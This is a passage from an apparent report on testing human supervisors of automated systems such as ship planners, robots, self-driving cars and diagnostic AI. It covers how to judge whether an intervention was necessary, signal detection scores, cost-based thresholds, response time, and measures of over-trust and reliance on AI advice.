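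On this scale, the participants' actions while intervening averaged 3.16, compared with 1.91 for human demonstrations of the same tasks. In 30.1% of the stretches under human control, the robot ended up further from its goal than it was when the person took over. Only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant and task, were better than the action the robot would have taken.

The robot's individual actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but people tended to step in after it had stopped getting closer to the goal or started getting further from it. A rule based on recent progress predicted held-out interventions better than one based on the quality of the current action. It found 61% of them, compared with 45%. It was still a weak predictor, since people were intervening at fewer than one in five of the moments it picked out. The paper describes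 participants as intervening when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. If they were instructed to do this, the finding partly reflects those instructions.

People who step in when progress looks slow will intervene unnecessarily when a system is slow but safe, and may miss one that is moving quickly towards an accident. Some of the Storfjorden officers fit this pattern, taking over from an acceptable plan because they wanted to turn sooner. But navigating a ship may otherwise have little in common with watching a stuck robot.

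With computed values, the examiner can score thousands of decisions by the same standard and measure how much an intervention helped. However, the values that Teegavarapu and colleagues used show how good an action is if the reference policy takes over immediately afterwards, which is different from whether an intervention was necessary. For example, a robot that keeps moving its gripper left and then right will never finish by itself, yet each movement looks nearly harmless because it wastes only a step or two if an expert acts next. To judge necessity, the examiner needs the value of leaving the robot's own software in control. One way to estimate this is by replay, letting that software run on many times from the same point.

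The choice of reward matters just as much. The robot's reward covered finishing the task and finishing it quickly, so a low value meant delay rather than danger. A value for ships would need to include the harm from a collision and some penalty for frightening another crew. An examiner cannot use the supervised system's own penalties for this. The ship planner that Jose and colleagues tested always chose the course with the lowest total penalty, so by its own penalties no intervention could improve on its choice.

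A reference policy may also assign a higher value to one good solution than to another. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the reference policy's values were at least as high for the actions of the robots' final software as for the human corrections, though both finished the tasks about 70% to 80% of the time. They suggest that the two used different methods, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. Scoring a supervisor by distance from the reference policy could therefore penalise a sound alternative.

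### Hard cases

In the fifth Storfjorden encounter, a ferry that was entitled to hold its course gave way to a larger cruise ship, contrary to the rule on crossing. Five of the seven officers then took over, although the experts saw no need to. The five included the two officers who came dangerously near another ship (a close-quarters situation) and who still said in interviews afterwards that they thought they had acted adequately.

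If the experts were right about the system's plan, all five interventions were unnecessary. The two close-quarters situations followed an officer's takeover, so they don't prove that the experts were right about what would have happened without one. A run without a takeover would check this more directly.

Even if that run confirmed the verdict, some of the five officers may have been justified. The experts could watch the ferry give way and see how the encounter ended, while the officers had a minute or two to make sense of a ship that was not following the rules. When most of the people tested disagree with the reference answer, the examiner should show the case to a second panel that sees only what the people tested saw. Whatever that panel decides, the two officers who got dangerously close to another ship without realising it made a serious handling mistake.

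#### A takeover that prevents a small risk

Suppose a supervisor takes over a ship because she correctly estimates a 2% chance of a collision. In about 98 of 100 such cases, there would have been no collision without her, so an examiner who replays each case once will call nearly all of her interventions unnecessary. But if no one intervened, a ship with ten such encounters a day would have a collision about every five days, which no shipping company would accept. The standard should therefore state how much risk is tolerable as well as which harm is unacceptable. If the limit were a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision, all 100 interventions would count as necessary.

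Someone setting the limit can weigh the possible harm against the disruption of taking over. If taking over removes the risk and creates none of its own, it is worthwhile when the probability of the harm multiplied by its severity exceeds the severity of the disruption. At a 2% risk, the harm has to be more than 50 times as bad as the disruption. A collision between ships easily meets that test, but a late delivery may not. Measuring small risks takes many replays, however. If the true risk is 2%, an examiner would need about 150 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing even one collision.

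Experienced drivers sometimes intervene before the danger shows up in measurements. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InterScenes*, recorded takeovers in a production car with assisted driving switched on in Shanghai traffic. Some drivers took over when the margins were already small. In another case, the driver took over while there was still plenty of room and explained afterwards that they had anticipated how the situation would develop. An examiner who looked only at distances at the moment of takeover would mark that driver down. But the driver's explanation does not prove that the danger was real, so the examiner also needs to replay the case over the following seconds.

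#### A right decision with a bad correction

A supervisor on a ship may correctly reject an AI system's dangerous plan and then steer into another hazard. Her intervention was still necessary, because necessity depends on what the system would have done. The examiner should record a correct decision and a failed correction, because the supervisor needs practice in handling the ship but no retraining in when to intervene. To pass someone as competent, the examiner should require both a correct decision and a successful correction.

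A 2018 crash in California shows how the separate judgements about an intervention can differ. According to Waymo's collision report (2018), one of its cars was driving itself at about 21 mph when a car on its left began moving into its lane to get around a truck. The test driver took over "out of an abundance of caution" and started to change lanes to the right. He had not seen a motorcyclist coming up from behind to pass, and his car hit the motorcycle and injured its rider. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) reports that in the company's simulation the software slowed down, shifted slightly within its lane and avoided both vehicles.

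If the simulation is right, the driver didn't need to take over from the software when a car moved towards him. His decision may well have been justified anyway, since he had only a moment to make it. His correction was bad because he changed lanes without seeing what was there. The company that ran the simulation also built the software and had an interest in the result, so an independent replay would be stronger evidence.

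#### An AI that is better than the experts

A panel of experts can set reliable answers to a test only if its members can recognise a good decision. If the system makes better decisions than they do, they may reject a good plan because it is unfamiliar. A supervisor who shares their habits will then be marked correct for overruling the plan, while one who rightly leaves the system alone will be marked as having missed a necessary intervention. Even unanimous experts can be wrong, because they may all have learned the same habits.

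The remedy is to check the experts' verdict against an outcome that does not depend on their opinion. At sea, that can be how close the vessels come when nobody takes over. In radiology, a biopsy may show that the software was right about a shadow the panel had dismissed. Where the outcome takes years to appear or nobody can measure it, the examiner can plant errors whose consequences are certain, like the car programmed to cross a motorcyclist's path. This tests whether a supervisor catches plain failures, but not whether she would be right to overrule the system in a close case that the experts themselves might get wrong.

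## Scoring a supervisor's decisions

Once the examiner has a reference answer for every scenario, each decision has one of four outcomes.

| | Intervention was necessary | Intervention was unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor intervened | Hit | Unnecessary intervention |
| Supervisor did not intervene | Miss | Correct non-intervention |

An intervention that comes too late to work counts as a miss. Three scores follow from the four counts:

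- Sensitivity = hits / (hits + misses)
- Specificity = correct non-interventions / (correct non-interventions + unnecessary interventions)
- Accuracy = (hits + correct non-interventions) / all decisions

Suppose a supervisor sees 10 bad plans and 30 sound ones, and takes over on 8 of the bad plans and 3 of the sound ones. Her sensitivity is 8/10 = 0.80, her specificity is 27/30 = 0.90, and her accuracy is 35/40 = 0.875.

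Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how many plans of each kind the test contains. This makes it a poor score when bad plans are rare. If 1% of plans are bad, a supervisor who never intervenes has an accuracy of 99% and a sensitivity of zero. An examiner should therefore always report sensitivity and specificity separately.

### The scores in the Storfjorden test

Across the 56 runs of the Storfjorden test, the officers had as many hits as correct non-interventions, and as many misses as unnecessary interventions. An intervention must therefore have been needed in half the runs, or 28 (hits plus misses). Each of the seven officers sailed all eight encounters, so four encounters needed an intervention, which matches the number of planted errors that Madsen and colleagues reported.

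Officer 1 took over in seven of the eight encounters and caught all four bad plans, for a sensitivity of 1. The other three takeovers were unnecessary, so this officer's specificity was 1/4 = 0.25 and accuracy was 5/8 = 0.625. The perfect sensitivity is weak evidence of skill, because someone who picked seven of the eight encounters at random would catch all four bad plans half the time.

Officer 4, who took over only twice, had a sensitivity of at most 2/4 = 0.5. If both takeovers were necessary, officer 4's accuracy was 6/8 = 0.75, higher than officer 1's, even though officer 4 let two bad plans through. Officer 7 had the highest accuracy of the group, with high sensitivity and high specificity.

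The scores also depended on the encounter. All seven officers took over in the eighth, as the experts thought they should. Only two agreed with the experts in the fifth, where a ferry gave way against the rules. A test of encounters like the eighth would give everyone a perfect score. Examiners can compare two people's scores only if both faced the same scenarios, or different scenarios that earlier candidates found equally hard.

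### Separating ability from readiness to intervene

Officer 1 may have been worse than officer 4 at telling bad plans from sound ones, or just quicker to take over. Signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, provides separate measures of this ability and of readiness to take over. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to tests of how well people catch errors in AI-assisted work.

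According to signal detection theory, the supervisor forms an impression of how wrong each plan is and intervenes when that impression passes a threshold. Bad plans look worse on average, but the impressions overlap, because a sound plan can look alarming in heavy traffic and a bad one can look harmless. In the simplest version, impressions of sound plans follow a bell curve, and impressions of bad plans follow another of the same width with a higher average.

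The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). It measures how well the supervisor can tell the two kinds of plan apart, and a d′ of zero means that she is guessing. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means that she intervenes readily, and a positive c means that she is reluctant. The formulas are:

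- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, or sensitivity. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of sound plans where the supervisor took over. It equals 1 minus specificity. The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. For example, z(0.50) = 0, z(0.80) = 0.84, z(0.20) = −0.84 and z(0.95) = 1.64.

Here are three imaginary supervisors who took a test in which half of the plans were bad:

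| Supervisor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Eager | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.64 | −0.82 | 0.725 |
| Reluctant | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.725 |

All three are about equally good at recognising a bad plan. The eager supervisor misses one bad plan in 20 but takes over on half of the sound ones, while the reluctant supervisor lets half of the bad plans through. Both need to change how readily they take over, and more practice at reading traffic would not address that. A supervisor with a d′ of 0.5 would instead need to learn what a bad plan looks like.

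The eager and reluctant supervisors have the same accuracy despite making opposite errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises research on AI assistance for overlooking this. Studies often measure how accurate people are and how often they agree with the AI, but neither figure shows whether the system's design has changed how much evidence people require. According to the paper, people whose AI support is built around hypotheses rather than recommendations require about as much evidence as people with no AI help.

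A poor display can lower even a skilled supervisor's d′. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between whether the relevant cues are available in time and whether the person can detect them. If the chart does not show a small boat, everyone's d′ will fall. The examiner should therefore compare people who used the same display.

#### Applying the theory to eight encounters

Officer 1's hit rate was 1, and z(1) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms and 1 to the numbers of bad and sound plans. Officer 1's hit rate becomes 4.5/5 = 0.9 and the false-alarm rate 3.5/5 = 0.7, so d′ is 0.76 and c is −0.90.

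Officer 4 took over twice, and both, one or neither of those plans could have been bad. With the same correction, d′ would be 1.28, 0 or −1.28 respectively, and c would be 0.64, 0.52 or 0.64. c is positive in all three cases, so Officer 4 was reluctant to intervene, but the number of takeovers alone doesn't show how well the officer recognised bad plans.

Even with every outcome known, eight encounters are too few to measure ability. The 95% confidence interval for officer 1's d′ runs roughly from −1.4 to 2.9, or from worse than guessing to excellent. The correction also caps d′ at 2.56, the score for getting all eight encounters right. The difference in readiness between officers 1 and 4 is better supported, but it is exaggerated because they were picked from a group of seven as contrasting cases.

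### How costs set the best threshold

The best threshold for taking over depends on how much worse a miss is than an unnecessary takeover. Suppose a miss does 10 units of harm, an unnecessary takeover does 1, and correct decisions do none. If the supervisor thinks a plan has probability P of being bad, the expected harm is 10 × P if she leaves it alone and 1 × (1 − P) if she takes over. Taking over does less expected harm when P is above 1/11, or about 9%. She should therefore overrule many plans that she believes are probably sound.

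*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the general rule. In the terms used here, it is:

β* = (share of sound plans / share of bad plans) × (V₁ + C₁) / (V₂ + C₂)

C₁ is the cost of an unnecessary intervention and C₂ is the cost of a miss. V₁ is the value of correctly leaving a sound plan alone, and V₂ is the value of a hit. The supervisor should intervene when what she sees is more than β* times as likely with a bad plan as with a sound one. If the evidence for sound and bad plans follows two bell curves of equal width, the best criterion is the natural logarithm of β* divided by d′.

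For the balanced supervisor, whose d′ is 1.68, the rule gives the following results if V₁ and V₂ are zero:

| Share of plans that are bad | Cost of a miss, in unnecessary interventions | β* | Best hit rate | Best false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 10 | 0.1 | 99% | 70% |
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 30% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.099 | 99% | 70% |

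If half of the plans are bad and a miss is ten times as bad as an unnecessary takeover, this supervisor should take over from 70% of the sound plans. Officer 1 took over from 75% of them, which could have been close to the best policy even though it looked overcautious. If an unnecessary takeover counts as 1 penalty point and a miss as 10, officer 1's three unnecessary takeovers total 3 points and officer 4's two misses total at least 20. Accuracy ranked officer 4 above officer 1 because it treats both errors as equally bad.

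Candidates told to intervene "if necessary" have to guess how the examiner weighs missed interventions against unnecessary ones. The examiner should state these weights before the test, then add up each candidate's weighted errors. This total is the most useful single score for a particular job, but the examiner still needs d′ (sensitivity) and c (response bias) to decide what training someone needs.

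Taking over also replaces the system's decision with the supervisor's own, which may be worse. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) includes this risk in a signal detection model of people who can accept or reject an AI's advice. In the model, people who are about as accurate as the AI do best with no general leaning towards accepting or rejecting its advice. When the AI is more accurate, they do better if they lean towards accepting, and this leaning helps more as they get better at telling right advice from wrong.

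An employer can shift a supervisor's threshold for intervening by changing the consequences the supervisor faces for doing so. *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?*, an article from the Norwegian industry group Ocean Autonomy Cluster, describes plans for automated ferries between Lavik and Oppedal. The contract requires at least 10% of departures to run without human intervention from 2027, rising to 80% by 2034. The ferry company could face penalties of up to 240 million kroner for missing its automation targets, and it must log every manual override.

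Asbjørn Lein Aalberg, a safety researcher quoted in the article, expects crews to act when danger is clear but warns that the penalties may make them slower to take control when they are uncertain. In the formula, the penalty raises the cost of intervening for the company and crew without changing the harm a collision would do to passengers. Researchers could test his prediction in a simulator by giving the same encounters to crews with and without a penalty and comparing their criteria for taking control.

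### How many scenarios a test needs

If a test contains four bad plans, a candidate who catches 70% of bad plans on average has a 24% chance of catching all four (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24) and scoring 100% for sensitivity. At 95% confidence, catching all four shows only that a candidate's true catch rate is above about 47%.

To show at the same confidence that someone misses fewer than 5% of bad plans, the examiner needs to see them catch 59 in a row. A person who misses exactly 5% has a 4.8% chance (0.95^59) of doing this. For 58 in a row, the chance is 5.1%, just over the 5% limit. If the test also includes 59 sound plans to measure specificity, and each run lasts five minutes, the whole test will take almost ten hours.

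A test that allows no misses also fails many good supervisors. Someone who misses only 2% of bad plans has a 70% chance of missing at least one of the 59 and failing. If the test allows one miss, fewer good supervisors fail, but the examiner needs 93 bad plans to support the same claim.

These figures assume the scenarios are a fair sample of the bad plans a supervisor will meet, and that each is a separate test of her ability. Showing her the same encounter 59 times would mostly test her memory. Even 59 different crossing encounters would provide little evidence about what she would do if the system failed to detect a ship in fog.

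For most training purposes, a shorter test is enough. An instructor deciding what a student should practise next can learn a lot from eight encounters and an interview, and a wrong guess wastes only an afternoon. An examiner who certifies someone to supervise ships alone needs much stronger evidence. Researchers testing whether a course works can combine results from many people, so they need fewer runs from each, provided their analysis treats each person's runs as related.

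### When bad decisions are rare

In a test where half of the plans are bad, 80% of the balanced supervisor's interventions are necessary. Suppose she then supervises a working system that makes a bad decision 1% of the time, and her hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. Out of 1,000 decisions:

- 10 are bad, of which she stops 8 and misses 2
- 990 are sound, of which she stops 198 and leaves 792 alone

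She intervenes 206 times, and only 8 of those interventions, about 4%, are necessary. She is still exactly as good at recognising a bad plan as she was in the test, and she has cut the number of bad decisions that go ahead from 10 to 2. The share of necessary interventions fell because there were many more sound decisions than in the test for her to stop by mistake. From that share alone, her manager might conclude that she is far too cautious.

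For half of her interventions to be necessary, she would have to keep stopping 80% of the bad decisions while stopping only about 0.8% of the sound ones. That would require a d′ of about 3.25, nearly twice her current d′.

The 198 unnecessary interventions may also create danger, as two did in the fifth Storfjorden encounter. If each of the supervisor's eight necessary interventions prevents an accident, her supervision does more harm than good once more than eight of the unnecessary ones, or about 4%, each cause an equally bad accident. An employer should find out how often unnecessary interventions cause accidents in ordinary work.

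A sensible supervisor would also change her threshold when she moved from the test to the working system. With the same costs, the formula for β* gives a value 99 times higher when 1% of plans are bad than when half are. She should therefore intervene less often, and will miss a larger share of the bad plans as a result. This means her hit rate and false-alarm rate from the test don't predict her rates at work. In theory, d′ does not depend on how common bad plans are, so it is the better score to carry over. But the theory does not account for attention fading after hours of sound plans.

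### Scoring timeliness separately

Sensitivity counts only interventions made in time, so it combines judgement with speed. Suppose a supervisor rejects nine out of ten bad plans but takes over too late on two of those nine. Her sensitivity is 7/10. Splitting this into 9/10 for judgement and 7/9 for timeliness shows that she mainly needs to practise acting sooner.

In *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, Sherry and Bashatah divide response time into three parts. Detection time is how long the person takes to recognise the situation, reaction time is how long she then takes to act, and machine response time is how long the machine takes to respond, for example while a car brakes. They compare the total with the time between the first sign of trouble and the accident.

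The buffer is the time available minus the time needed. *Model-Based Analysis of Standard Operating Procedures' Role in Abnormal and Emergency Events* (Bashatah and Sherry, 2022) defines the probability of failure as the chance that the buffer is below zero. Both times vary between occasions, so an average can hide many failures. Suppose a navigator has 60 seconds to regain control of a ship and needs 40 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 15 seconds. Her average buffer is 20 seconds, but if her times follow a bell curve, she will be late about 9% of the time.

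Sherry and Bashatah propose that a failure rate below 0.1% is acceptable. The navigator would need about 86 seconds to meet that standard, and probably more, because a bell curve often underestimates how many responses are very slow. An examiner could not confirm such a low rate by testing her, because showing it at 95% confidence would take 2,995 runs without a late response, or about 250 hours at five minutes a run. Sherry and Bashatah instead simulate each step of a procedure many times on a computer, using estimates of how long people take, so their 0.1% is a standard for designing the job rather than a pass mark for one person.

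#### When nobody could respond in time

Some accidents happen too quickly for any supervisor to prevent. Sherry and Bashatah examined ten rear-end crashes from a set of automated-vehicle accidents. They judged intervention impossible in seven, where avoiding the crash would have required braking harder than 0.7 g. At 0.7 g, a car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 56 metres to stop, even if the driver reacts instantly. In the other three, the driver could have prevented the crash by braking harder, so only those three should count against a driver's score.

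The same problem can arise over minutes. When smoke entered the cockpit of Swissair flight 111, the crew had 18 minutes before the aircraft hit the water, but the procedures for smoke and fire could take 20 to 30 minutes. Bashatah and Sherry classify this as insufficient time, and distinguish it from accidents in which the crew had enough time but took too long, often because an alert was ambiguous or the written procedure left out a step. More practice at the same procedure may help in the second kind of accident, but it can't help when the procedure itself takes longer than the time available.

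#### Existing time standards

US guidance for certifying airliners has test pilots delay their response to an autopilot fault, allowing one second for detection and three for reaction. Sherry and Bashatah trace the three-second figure to a 1968 document, written when crews monitored their autopilots constantly. Test pilots also know which fault is coming and how to respond, while airline pilots on an ordinary flight do not expect one. Sherry and Bashatah argue that aviation standards should use the range of times that real operators need.

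UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can drive themselves until they signal the driver to take over, and it requires at least 10 seconds for the transition. That may be enough for a driver who has been doing something undemanding, but a deeply distracted driver in city traffic may need longer.

Ships have no comparable standard, but captains already take over at short notice when a junior officer calls them to the bridge. For *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners about these calls. The captains said they took an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and some said they took as long as ten. For the most stressful call they could remember, they estimated needing 3.1 minutes and having 8.1 available. More experienced captains did not report being faster.

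The Storfjorden officers had only one to two minutes. The captains' times are not directly comparable, because they come from memory and include the walk to the bridge, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some Storfjorden errors may be due to lack of time. An examiner can check this by repeating the encounters with more time. If d′ rises, the officers could recognise bad plans but needed longer to do so.

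Rewarding speed would encourage takeovers like the 15-second one in Storfjorden, which left little time to check the radar. The examiner should give full marks for any correct takeover that is made before the deadline and leaves enough time for the manoeuvre to work. The examiner should also record how much time was left before the deadline, to identify people who are regularly almost late.

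## Measuring over-trust

A supervisor who lets a bad plan through may have examined it and missed the fault, or may have trusted the system and hardly looked. Supervisors who missed the fault need practice at reading traffic, while those who hardly looked need to learn when to check, even if they already read traffic well.

Counting how often a supervisor agrees with the system doesn't show whether she over-trusts it. A supervisor who accepts everything unread is exactly as accurate as the system, so she looks skilled until it makes a mistake. But frequent agreement doesn't prove over-trust, since two competent navigators looking at the same radar will often choose the same turn independently.

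### Asking people how much they trust the system

A trial with heart sounds shows that a questionnaire, the obvious alternative, can reveal little about over-trust. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call the participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each recording came with an AI recommendation. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited the recommendations so that it got steadily worse. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a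 further sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. Their average agreement with the statement "I trust the system" fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, where 3 is neutral. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said it had got worse.

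The task had only two possible answers and the system was wrong on all of the last ten recordings, so every mistake participants made there matched its recommendation. They therefore sided with the system 42% of the time there, while rating their trust in it as neutral. Half of the participants also classified each sound before seeing the recommendation. The accuracy of these unaided judgements did not decline significantly over the session, but participants' confidence in them fell, and it fell before their trust in the system did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves rather than the AI.

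Questionnaires have some value as a measure of over-trust. In an experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, people who accepted more of an AI's biased advice also reported following it more (a correlation of 0.49) and trusting medical AI more (0.35). Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, about 24% for reported following and 12% for trust. That may be enough to compare large groups, but it is far too little to judge one person.

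People are also poor judges of how well they understand a system. The Storfjorden officers' reports of their own understanding did not correlate with the accuracy of their decisions. With seven officers, only a correlation above about 0.75 could have been distinguished from chance, so the study could have missed a moderate one. Still, an examiner could not have used those reports to identify the officers who needed more training.

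### Asking for the supervisor's own answer first

Researchers can measure over-trust more closely by asking people for two answers, one before they see the AI's advice and one after. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice, and 20 of them used this protocol.

A doctor's final diagnosis alone does not show whether an AI misled her. If she and the AI give the same wrong diagnosis, the AI may have led her to abandon a correct one, or she may have already made the same mistake alone, in which case the AI did not mislead her but may have strengthened her belief. If her final diagnosis is right, she may have reached it alone or taken it from the AI.

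Researchers can also change what the advice is called. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (*AI adoption by human experts*, 2026) asked 372 Danish family doctors to diagnose and treat imaginary patients with possible urinary tract infections, before and after seeing a test result. Some doctors saw the result presented as an AI prediction, and others saw it presented as an ordinary dipstick test with the same accuracy. This design separates doctors' response to AI from their general readiness to change their minds given new evidence.

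Asking people for an answer before they see the system's recommendation may change the behaviour that the examiner wants to measure. Designers use the same step to make people think before they see advice, a technique called cognitive forcing, and Raees and Papangelis list it among the methods that improved reliance in earlier studies. But in the last ten recordings of the heart-sound trial, participants who had committed to an answer first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation straight away. That difference is less than two standard errors, so it may be chance, but it is no evidence that answering first helps. Supervisors who answer first in a test may behave differently at work, where they usually see the system's proposal first.

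A separate group without the AI, like the one in Skitka's experiment, avoids this problem. Comparing the groups shows how much the AI changed average performance, but not which people it misled.

Supervising a ship raises two further difficulties. A navigator with one or two minutes to act has little time for an extra question. Several manoeuvres may also be safe, so her plan can differ from the system's even when both are acceptable. The examiner could instead ask narrower questions before showing the proposal, such as which ships she must keep clear of and whether holding course would be safe. If she identifies a ship that the proposal doesn't account for and then accepts the proposal anyway, that is good evidence that it swayed her.

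### Competing definitions of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis found three definitions of appropriate reliance in the research. Ten of the 22 studies used the traditional view, which is based only on the AI's advice and the person's final answer. Another ten used the appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. This view also includes the person's first answer, and it counts only cases in which either the person or the AI, but not both, was right at first. Two studies used the dominance view, from Cabitza and colleagues, which covers every combination of first answer, advice and final answer and classifies each outcome as beneficial or detrimental.

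| Own answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
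| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

Some of the labels are confusing. For example, "beneficial over-reliance" describes a person who corrects her own mistake by taking good advice, which is not over-trust in any ordinary sense.

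The main measures in the review are:

- Agreement fraction = final decisions that match the AI / all decisions
- Switch fraction = decisions changed to match the AI / decisions with initial disagreement
- Over-reliance = right first answers changed to wrong because of the AI / decisions with initial disagreement
- Under-reliance = wrong final answers despite right advice / decisions with initial disagreement
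- Accuracy with initial disagreement = right final answers after initial disagreement / decisions with initial disagreement
- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong answers changed to match right advice / all wrong answers that met right advice
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right answers kept despite wrong advice / all right answers that met wrong advice
- Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

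Weight of advice applies to numerical judgements. If a navigator expects to pass another ship at 400 metres, the system predicts 800, and she settles on 700, she has moved 300 of the 400 metres towards the system's prediction, so the weight is 0.75. Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down and give RSR the same numerator and denominator, which would always make it 1. The list instead gives versions based on what the measures are meant to capture.

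#### Four supervisors with the same first answers

An example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Four imaginary supervisors each make 100 decisions with two possible answers. The AI is right in 80. Working alone, each supervisor is right in 60 of those 80 and in 10 of the other 20. They therefore disagree with the AI 30 times, and the AI is right in 20 of those disagreements. All four keep their first answer when the AI agrees with it, and differ only in how they respond to disagreement:

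| Supervisor | Response to disagreement | Accuracy | Agreement with AI | Wrong answers when AI was wrong | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | Always switches | 80% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Loner | Never switches | 70% | 70% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Coin-tosser | Switches at random half the time | 75% | 85% | 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Discerning | Takes 15 of 20 right suggestions and 2 of 10 wrong ones | 83% | 87% | 60% | 0.75 | 0.80 |

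The coin-tosser and the discerning supervisor agree with the AI about equally often, although the coin-tosser is guessing. Under the traditional view, every wrong answer after wrong advice counts as over-reliance, so the loner over-relied on the AI in half of the cases where it was wrong. But she never took its advice, and her ten errors only happened to match the AI's. The discerning supervisor gives much better final answers than the loner, yet looks worse on this count.

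"Over-reliance" has more than one definition. If it means giving a wrong answer after wrong advice, the follower's rate is 100%. By the formula in the list, her rate is 33%, because she gave up a right answer in 10 of her 30 disagreements. Comparing two studies therefore requires checking which calculation each one used.

RAIR and RSR are most useful together. If a person switches at random with any fixed probability, the two scores add up to 1 on average, as they do for the follower, the loner and the coin-tosser. A total above 1 is evidence that a person can tell good advice from bad. Together, the scores separate this ability from readiness to switch, applying the approach of signal detection theory to disagreements.

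The two measures leave out mistakes that the supervisor and the AI both make. The example has ten of these, and in real work each would let a bad decision through. An examiner should count them separately, because they show that the supervisor is weak at the task itself, which no change in trust would fix.

Disagreements are also scarce when the AI and the supervisor are both usually right. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the supervisor is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the supervisor will be right and the AI wrong in only four or five cases out of 100. RSR is calculated only from those cases, so a useful test needs planted errors.

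Most evidence on these measures comes from people with little at stake. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were novices, mostly online workers, and most studies measured reliance over a single session. Researchers know little about RAIR and RSR in professionals who have used one system for a year.

### Following wrong advice

In an early study of professionals, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. Among the inexperienced radiologists, about 80% of ratings were correct when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. A drop that large is hard to explain by differences in difficulty between mammograms. However, Sánchez (2026) cautions in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single studies or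 weak designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

People also follow wrong advice on questions where the AI's confidence is low. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, selected questions on which a language model, GPT-5-mini, had reported low confidence. The questions ranged from reading comprehension to judging whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. Some online workers answered alone, while others first saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The model's own answer was right on 46 of the 122 questions in the analysis. Workers adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

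The 61% includes some correct answers. Workers who adopted a suggestion on those questions were right 22% of the time, presumably because the model's second suggestion was sometimes correct. In about 48% of responses, then, a worker adopted a suggestion and was wrong. Each worker gave only one answer, so we can't tell how many would have made the same mistake alone.

Results from the group without AI help suggest that many workers would have answered wrongly anyway on the questions that the model got wrong. On those questions, people working alone were right only 19% of the time and people who saw the suggestions were right 25% of the time, which is not a significant difference. On the questions that the model got right, the suggestions raised accuracy from 44% to 61%. Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance. The workers did fail to catch the AI's mistakes, but on average the wrong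 suggestions did not make them less accurate than they would have been alone.

On 15 of the wider set of 191 low-confidence questions, however, most people working alone answered correctly, but most of those who saw two wrong suggestions did not. Several of these questions were tedious, and Xu and colleagues think the suggestions gave people a way to skip careful work. Suggestions tended to help when they were easy to verify, for example because they pointed to the relevant part of a long story.

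The heart-sound trial is stronger evidence of harm. Once the system's reliability fell to 60% or below, participants did worse with its recommendations than without them, on sounds that many of them could classify correctly. They were still more accurate than the system, so they did override some of its errors, but too few to match their unaided accuracy.

### Rejecting good advice

A supervisor can also rely on a system too little and override it when it is right. A test can measure this error only if it includes cases where the AI is right.

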